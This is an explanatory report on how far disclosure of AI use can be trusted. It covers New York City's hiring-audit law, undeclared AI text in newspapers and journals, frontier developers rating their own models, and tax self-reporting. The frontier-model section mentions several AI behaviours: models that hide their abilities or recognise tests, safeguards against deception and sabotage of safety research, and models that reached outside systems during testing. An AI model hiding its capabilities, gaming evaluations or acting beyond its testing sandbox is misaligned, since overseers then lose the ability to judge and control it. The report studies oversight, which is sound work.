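The United Kingdom asks public bodies to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The government made these records mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to a March 2025 report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The number would be small even if every department complied, because the requirement leaves out most internal tools. The records alone can't show how many are missing, and the main source for a full list of the tools is the departments themselves.

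## How often employers, researchers and publishers disclose AI use

Private organisations leave fewer public records of their AI use than governments do, so outsiders depend even more on what those organisations declare. New York City's Local Law 144, a hiring law with small penalties, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. The city has enforced it since July 2023.

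### Who decides whether the law covers a tool

Local Law 144 requires employers to repeat the bias audit every year, post a summary on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, but in practice each employer decides whether its program is an "automated employment decision tool" that the law covers.

A program counts as such a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that meet this test under the department's rules:

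- The employer relies on the program's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a different conclusion, including one that a person had reached.

Suppose the supermarket chain chooses staff by combining the ranking program's score (40%), an interview (35%) and work experience (25%). The law covers the program because the score has the largest weight. If the chain lowers the score to 34% and raises the interview to 41%, it can conclude that the law no longer applies, although mostly the same people would get the jobs. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the chain interviewed only the 20 highest-ranked applicants, since the score alone would then eliminate everyone else.

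Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Someone who examined only the software could not tell whether the law covered it, because that depends on how recruiters use the score. The US federal test of whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision has the same weakness.

The law also regulates only employers, although most of them rent their tools from vendors who hold the technical details. The city does not collect the audits in one place, and job seekers have no formal way to dispute an employer's conclusion that the law does not apply.

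### What job seekers could find

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested the law from a job applicant's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

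| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers drew it from a list that included employers they knew from a pilot search for audits, which probably raised the number of audits they found.

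Nobody knows how many employers use a covered tool, so these low percentages don't show how many broke the law. If 10% of the 267 employers with New York jobs used one, about half of those users published an audit, and the share falls to about one in ten if 50% did. This calculation assumes that only employers using a covered tool publish audits, but at least one employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software was not covered.

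Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have been right. One of the other three used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, which is one way to comply.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit or notice cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. The term describes what the public knows, since the employer is in fact either complying or not.

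The researchers give seven possible reasons for the silence. The second column of the table compares each with the duties in the law.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is the employer complying? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated tool | Yes |
| It uses a tool but has never heard of the law | No, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is right |
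| It accepts that the law applies but is still waiting for an auditor | No, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds it to reduce its legal risk | No |
| It has an audit and sends notices by email or post | Yes for the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has published the documents where people cannot find them | Probably not, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

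Neither guidance nor a clearer rule would stop an employer from withholding its audit. An official would have to demand documents to discover the withholding.

Several employers posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. They evidently misunderstood the law or hoped that applicants would misunderstand it. The law can still cover a tool if the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion or uses the score to overrule a person's decision.

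There is also some evidence of employers deliberately withholding audit results. The bias audit under Local Law 144 compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, but US discrimination investigators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look closer. An employer that publishes a bad result may therefore be giving evidence to people who want to sue it.

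Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8, though possibly only because it had stopped using the tool. This suggests that employers are more likely to publish favourable audits, but it can't be proved from the published audits alone.

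### What the state's auditors found

On 2 December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a report on how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had received two complaints about automated hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

Part of the explanation was the city's telephone hotline, where 75% of the auditors' test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also describe unclear online instructions and incomplete complaint records.

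If real callers had the same experience, two complaints received would mean about eight were made, which is still very few for a city of New York's size. A more basic problem is that applicants mostly learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, so an employer that breaks the law by not sending one also makes a complaint less likely.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company could account for several of these, but if all 17 were real, the department had missed at least 16. Its staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

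The department took the 32 companies from lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had already published audits. The comparison between one problem and 17 therefore reflects how well officials check declarations and can't be used to estimate how many employers never declared. To look for those employers, the state auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that sell or use hiring tools.

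Sources also disagree about whether the department may search in this way. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempts it.

### The city's reply

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and receives two would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common.

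The point about resources is fairer. Six months earlier, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new money to enforce the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said the agency put education first, which is unlikely to persuade an employer that has read the law and decided to stay silent.

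The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check bias audits more thoroughly, consult technical experts and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found. If the department keeps its promises, it will check employers who publish audits more closely but will still have trouble finding those who publish nothing.

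The department has since become much more active overall. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In May 2026 the department was authorized to employ 561 people, the most in its history, but it had only 409. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given to the city council, lists cases involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a storage company and a used-car dealer, among others, but none under Local Law 144.

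That could change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing the city's existing laws. A month later the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), named algorithmic decisions as one of the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. The department also has a new research and analytics division, which could help it look for employers that have not disclosed their AI use.

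A bill before the city council would create an office of AI oversight inside the department. It has been in committee since 20 May (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 919*, 2026). The office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement. The portal would solve the hotline problem, but applicants would still need to know that software was used to judge them before they could complain.

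### A tick box for layoffs

Since March 2025, New York State has required employers that file official notices of large layoffs to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and to name the technology. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box.

If automation had contributed to 3% of these companies' layoffs, and each company had answered accurately and independently, the chance that none would have ticked the box is less than 1%. Either the true share was very low or companies were not reporting it, and both are plausible. A firm that lays off staff after losing a contract may honestly see no connection with AI, even if it also bought software that lets it manage with fewer people. The box specifies no minimum contribution, and a company gains nothing by ticking it.

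New York lawmakers have passed a bill that would require certain businesses to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and workforce decisions. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026) found no indication that the governor had signed it by 25 June. An annual report could ask more precise questions than a tick box, but it would still rely on employers' own answers.

### Undeclared AI in newspapers

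Written text offers a better comparison because researchers can estimate how much of it AI produced without asking the author. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The articles were published online by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in total.

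The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Seven (3.5%) disclosed that AI had helped to write them.

Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, the detector. If Pangram wrongly flagged an article, its writer had no AI use to disclose. But such errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap between detected and disclosed AI use, since Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release.

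The sample does not show what share of all AI-assisted articles carry a disclosure, because each newspaper counted once, no matter how much AI it used. Advance Publications, for example, used AI in 81% of its weather reports and disclosed it. A sample weighted by number of articles might have contained more disclosures.

Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two banned it. Few of the missing disclosures therefore broke a published rule, though they left readers uninformed. They are better evidence of what happens without a clear duty to disclose than of how often people violate one.

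Editors may also not know that a piece contains AI-generated text. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces from that summer and 0.7% of other articles. Guest contributors, such as politicians and executives, accounted for much of the AI use in the opinion pages. One local reporter's article appeared human-written except for a quotation, which probably came from a prepared statement. A newspaper in this position is like an employer whose vendor has added AI to a product without saying so. Russell and colleagues suggest asking contributors to declare their AI use and checking submissions for signs of it.

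### Undeclared AI in research papers

Academic journals are a closer parallel to regulation, because many require authors to declare AI use. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), used a detector on about 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024. Among the 2024 submissions, the detector found AI text in 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections.

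The AACR requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. Fewer than 25% did so, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). If this percentage refers to authors whose abstracts contained AI text, more than three quarters of them did not make the required disclosure.

Other journals have published only what authors declared. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted declarations in 82,829 manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network's 13 medical journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors had to answer a question about AI, and 2.7% said they had used it. The monthly share rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. In *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Authors and Reviewers*, Sarachaga and Steffens found that 70 of 961 authors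 declared AI use at *Eurosurveillance*, an infectious disease journal. Only 13 of the 70 gave the tool's version, which the journal also requires.

These percentages are easy to confuse because they describe different groups.

| Study | Group | Share that disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Newspaper articles flagged by a detector | 3.5% |
| AACR figure quoted by Price | Authors, apparently those who had used AI | Under 25% |
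| Perlis and colleagues | All manuscripts submitted | 2.7% |
| Sarachaga and Steffens | All authors in the system | 7% |

The 2.7% disclosure rate at JAMA probably understates AI use, and Perlis and colleagues expect under-reporting. If JAMA authors used AI as often as AACR authors did, about one in eight or nine of those who used it declared it. But the journals cover different fields, and nobody has published AI-detector results for the JAMA manuscripts.

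Peer reviewers declare AI use even less often. At *Eurosurveillance*, 2% said that they had used AI, and no JAMA journal had a rate above 0.9%. In a survey reported by NISO (2026), a standards organisation for publishing and libraries, 61% of early-career researchers and 45% of senior ones said that they used AI in peer review. These figures should be higher than the share of reviews involving AI, because someone who used it for one review out of twenty still counts as a user. Even so, the gap is large, and researchers seem much more willing to admit AI use in a survey than to an editor.

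One reason for low disclosure is that some journals forbid AI use. The AACR banned AI in peer review in late 2023, and the number of reviews with detectable AI text fell from 46 to 34 that quarter before rising again. In 2024, a detector flagged 348 of 7,211 reviews, or 4.8%. Reviewers who declare AI use under a ban are admitting that they broke the rules, so a journal that bans AI can expect few declarations and will learn little from them.

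### Does editing count as using AI?

Many authors who don't declare AI use may think their use doesn't need declaring. Half of the declarations at the JAMA journals mentioned language and editing, as did 61 of the 70 at *Eurosurveillance*. In the AACR study, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit AI text, which also suggests that many authors use AI for help with English. A researcher in Taiwan who writes a paper in Chinese and has AI translate it may consider every idea and sentence their own. The detector cannot distinguish that paper from one that AI wrote from scratch.

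Publishers also disagree about whether authors must disclose AI used only to edit their text. JAMA asks about AI used to create or edit a manuscript. Nature Portfolio, a large group of journals, does not require authors to declare AI that only improves grammar and style, according to the policy comparison in the University of Hong Kong's *GPT (Ghost-Penman-Typist)*. For abstracts at its 2026 annual meeting, the AACR let authors revise or translate their own text with AI and required disclosure only for new material, as Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* explains. An author who used AI only to correct grammar in submissions to all three would therefore have to declare it only to JAMA.

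Disclosure rates for AI use in writing can't be used to estimate disclosure rates for high-risk systems. Using AI to correct a paragraph does much less harm than wrongly rejecting a job applicant, and people may take a disclosure form more seriously when more depends on it. Companies also have lawyers and can face fines, whereas a scientist often fills in the journal's form alone at the end of a long submission.

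Other differences make silence more attractive to a company than to an author. An author who discloses AI use risks losing some trust, as the experiments described earlier found, but doesn't have to pay for an audit or a quality management system. An employer that declares a hiring tool in New York has to pay an auditor and may have to publish evidence that helps someone sue it. The text studies can't show which of these influences is stronger. But the AACR's experience suggests that compulsory disclosure is not enough when the people filling in the form don't expect anyone to check.

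The AACR could discover this only because the submitted text contained evidence of AI, which a hiring decision usually doesn't. Applicants can receive the same rejection letter whether a recruiter read their whole CV or a tool gave it a low score, so nobody can count the tools that employers failed to declare by running a detector over rejection letters.

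## Developers rating the danger of their own frontier models

Companies that sell frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, want everyone to know about them, unlike an employer with an undeclared hiring tool. Regulators therefore rarely have to ask whether the product is AI, but they depend on the developer's own judgement of how dangerous it is. Frontier developers write their own risk categories, test their models against them and decide which safeguards each category needs, whereas the software firm with the CV-ranking program has to use categories that lawmakers wrote.

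### From a threshold to a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds for the company's own models. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

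The rating takes four steps:

1. OpenAI writes the thresholds and attaches safeguards to each.
2. Its staff test a new model for the abilities in question.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards the model needs.
4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A High model needs its safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

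Everyone in this process works for OpenAI or sits on its board. They probably know the model better than anyone else, so their rating may well be right. But an outsider who sees only the rating can't tell whether they judged the model carefully or chose the rating that suited the company.

### Where judgement enters

Someone has to decide, for example, which targets count as reasonably well-defended. Developers can also change the thresholds. The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, because early thresholds were guesses about models that nobody had built yet. But a new threshold can lower a model's rating without making the model safer.

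Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone shut down a power grid, so developers give it smaller tasks and infer the danger from the results. These tests become less informative as models improve. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, because its models now score too high for the tests to show how much they have improved.

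The result also depends on elicitation, or how hard the testers try to draw out an ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, while one who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker can keep trying for as long as they can afford to. Better tools or extra training can also raise the success rate per attempt.

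A failed test shows only that the model did not do the task under the test conditions. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

Developers have the most discretion when test results are unclear, and two developers can honestly report the same evidence but rate a model differently. If the tests leave a 30% chance that the model is above a danger threshold, a developer that waits for proof will rate it below the threshold, while one that requires itself to rule out the danger will rate it above.

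Ordinary mistakes can also weaken a developer's rating of its own model. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR also considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. The miscounted answer looks like an honest error, but outsiders could hardly have found it without seeing the survey results.

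### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", separate from its category of high-risk systems. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes that threshold, or after the provider learns that it will.

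A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of pieces of text it trained on, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion pieces of text comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. This estimate is much less open to interpretation than a product's intended purpose, but the provider supplies the figures and outsiders can't easily confirm them.

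The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, but the Commission can reject the argument. By contrast, a provider that claims an exception for CV software under Article 6 can start selling the software once it has registered it.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on evidence such as test results and the number of users. This power matters because the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, and a small, efficiently trained model may be more capable than a large one.

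Once a model is in the category, its provider must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission supervises this work, but the provider is the first to judge how dangerous the model is.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in effect since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to closely follow California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

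| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | All providers of these models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Risk information for the public | No general duty to publish the risk assessment | A safety framework, and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model | Much the same as in California |
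| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

Neither state defines how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, which broadly means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow this framework, and if it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, though the law does not require it to use any.

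SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### What a "High" rating required of OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of not applying all the safeguards that its framework required for that rating. The safeguards that the group said were missing were meant to stop the model from behaving deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. California's AI safety law, SB 53, had been in force for just over a month, so breaking the framework could mean breaking the law. OpenAI disputed the accusation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

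OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

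The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be what its staff intended when they wrote the framework. But outsiders could not have known about the clarification until the model was on sale, which weakens OpenAI's case. If a developer can wait until a product's release to decide what its own rule means, the rule does little to restrain it. SB 53's good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements about the framework, but it does not excuse a failure to apply a required safeguard. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

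Developers can reduce this legal risk by writing a separate document for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its released models and, for models it uses only internally, some of the risks from getting around oversight. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

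Calvin has criticised Anthropic for being the first to create a weaker compliance framework of this kind, with no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts this criticism and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable aim when models change every few months, but a company that promises less in its legal document than in the one it advertises may be able to break the more ambitious promises without breaking the law.

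### Ratings that were higher than the evidence required

Although GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards were disputed, OpenAI had rated the model cautiously, treating it as High without definitive evidence that it reached that threshold. The rating led to limits on access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full access for developers who might automate the model at scale, and put the riskiest cybersecurity uses behind extra safeguards, including a programme for vetted professionals. Paying ChatGPT users could still use the model for everyday coding.

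Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse before establishing that the model needed them. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", though it acknowledged that the evidence could still support the old rating.

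OpenAI disclosed in the same month that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, though *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from OpenAI, described the evidence as preliminary. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. OpenAI was also responding to a security incident in which its models had reached outside systems during testing, so the possible rating was not the only reason for the pause.

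These cases show that developers don't always underrate the danger of their own models, but they can't show how often developers do. A company can earn public credit for a cautious rating, while outsiders can't tell an underrated model from a safe one. A company also gives up less by being cautious when it can still sell the product, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. The Astra case is better evidence because a pause in training delays the next product.

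Developers can also rate a risk too low because they don't know about a problem. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap that had existed for eleven months in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. A routine check of the safeguards might have revealed the gap, but a stricter threshold would not have.

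### What outsiders learned from access

On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's August misalignment rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

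The reason for a rating matters as much as the rating itself, because if a model is rated safe on the grounds that it can't do much damage, the same argument may fail for its successor a few months later. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version convinced them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could have reached the same overall rating but would have relied too much on the monitoring.

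METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and did not investigate the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and its comments did not change METR's conclusions.

Some outside tests do not address the developer's rating. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to study how much the model might speed up AI research. METR stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. A customer who reads that METR evaluated the model could easily assume that it verified compliance.

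In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and thinks they should not own shares in the companies they evaluate.

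The deeper access led to a sharper disagreement with Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators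 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Readers still can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions, so the public gets a second opinion from people who have seen the evidence. But the public has to trust their judgement, especially because METR found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

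METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies had agreed to take part, so the pilot can't show what METR would have found at a company that refused.

### Safety cases

A one-word risk rating such as "low" gives outsiders little to dispute. A safety case requires the developer to set out a structured argument about risk and support each step with evidence, as companies do in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models grow.

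In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company was putting the idea into practice. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The first review fills a gap in any system that checks models only when they go on sale, since a capable model can do damage inside the company before then.

A safety case lets reviewers disagree more precisely. Anthropic's misalignment assessment already takes roughly this form, with eight numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. A reviewer can accept the conclusion while rejecting one of the claims, or point out that the argument depends on a test that no longer works.

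But the developer still chooses the claims, and the science behind them is young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' current safety claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Until researchers agree on how to measure the danger, an inspector can check whether the developer ran the tests described in its safety case, but not whether passing them makes the model safe.

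## How self-declaration has worked in tax, banking and product safety

In older fields that rely on self-declaration, researchers have compared large numbers of declarations with the correct answers, which nobody can yet do for AI risk classifications. A tax auditor can recalculate a return, and a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays. These comparisons show when people declare accurately, but they depend on records that AI oversight may not have.

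### Income that somebody else also reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The next year, it randomly chose people from both groups and sent them letters threatening an audit.

Tax auditors in Denmark found almost no evasion on income that a third party had also reported, such as wages reported by an employer, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most Danish income.

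People who had been audited before or had received a threatening letter declared more of the income that only they reported, but no more of the income that third parties reported. The response to the letters shows that people declare more when they expect somebody to check. It doesn't prove that they had been lying, since a careless taxpayer may also recheck the figures after receiving a letter.

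The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, finds a similar pattern. The misreporting rates in the table come from its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

| What the IRS receives from others | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| A full report from the payer, who also deducts the tax (mostly wages) | 1% |
| A full report from the payer, who deducts no tax | 6% |
| Little or no report (for example, the profits of a one-person business) | 55% |

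The IRS projected that $696 billion of the tax Americans owed for 2022 was not paid voluntarily and on time. It attributed $179 billion of that to income with little or no outside reporting.

These rates come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumed that people's behaviour had not changed since. An update was due in autumn 2025, but the IRS has delayed it (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). The 2022 figures were still the latest in mid-November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*).

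Third-party reporting probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the 1% and 55% misreporting rates, because it wasn't randomly assigned and the two groups differ in other ways. An employee copies one number from a form, while a self-employed plumber has to add up a year of payments and subtract the cost of tools and petrol. Some of the plumber's extra errors would remain even if every customer reported their payments to the IRS.

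### What random audits can and cannot find

The IRS audits a random sample of returns for research, which lets it estimate misreporting among people it had no reason to suspect. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) used these audits to study 21.5 million people with income from a one-person business. About 28% reported that income correctly, about 65% reported too little (by $13,500 on average), and 7.5% too much (by $3,500 on average).

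In total, the amounts left out were about 33 times the amounts wrongly added. Random errors would be split more evenly between the two, so the incentive to pay less tax probably explains much of the imbalance, but not all of it, because people also forget income more easily than they invent it.

The IRS lacks the data to separate deliberate evasion from mistakes, according to GAO, and the two can be hard to tell apart even with good data. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) has since estimated that fraud alone costs the government $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or about 2% to 6% of all federal tax owed. Those figures can't be used to calculate how much of the $696 billion tax gap is deliberate, because GAO's estimate also covers income from the shadow economy, which people hide from the government on purpose.

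The audits also provide a rare test of how reliable a declaration of zero is. About 1.9 million taxpayers reported losses or no income. After the audit, 63% of them were still in that category and 37% moved to a higher one, some to a much higher one. These percentages do not apply to AI registers, but a regulator can measure how reliable an answer of "none" is in the same way, by checking a random sample of the organisations that gave it. California's technology department did not do this in either of its surveys.

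Even these audits miss a lot of unreported income. Examiners differ in skill, so the IRS estimates how much more the best examiner would have found and adds it to the total. The adjustment nearly doubles its estimate of the tax that individuals avoid by under-reporting, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For one-person businesses, it raises the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

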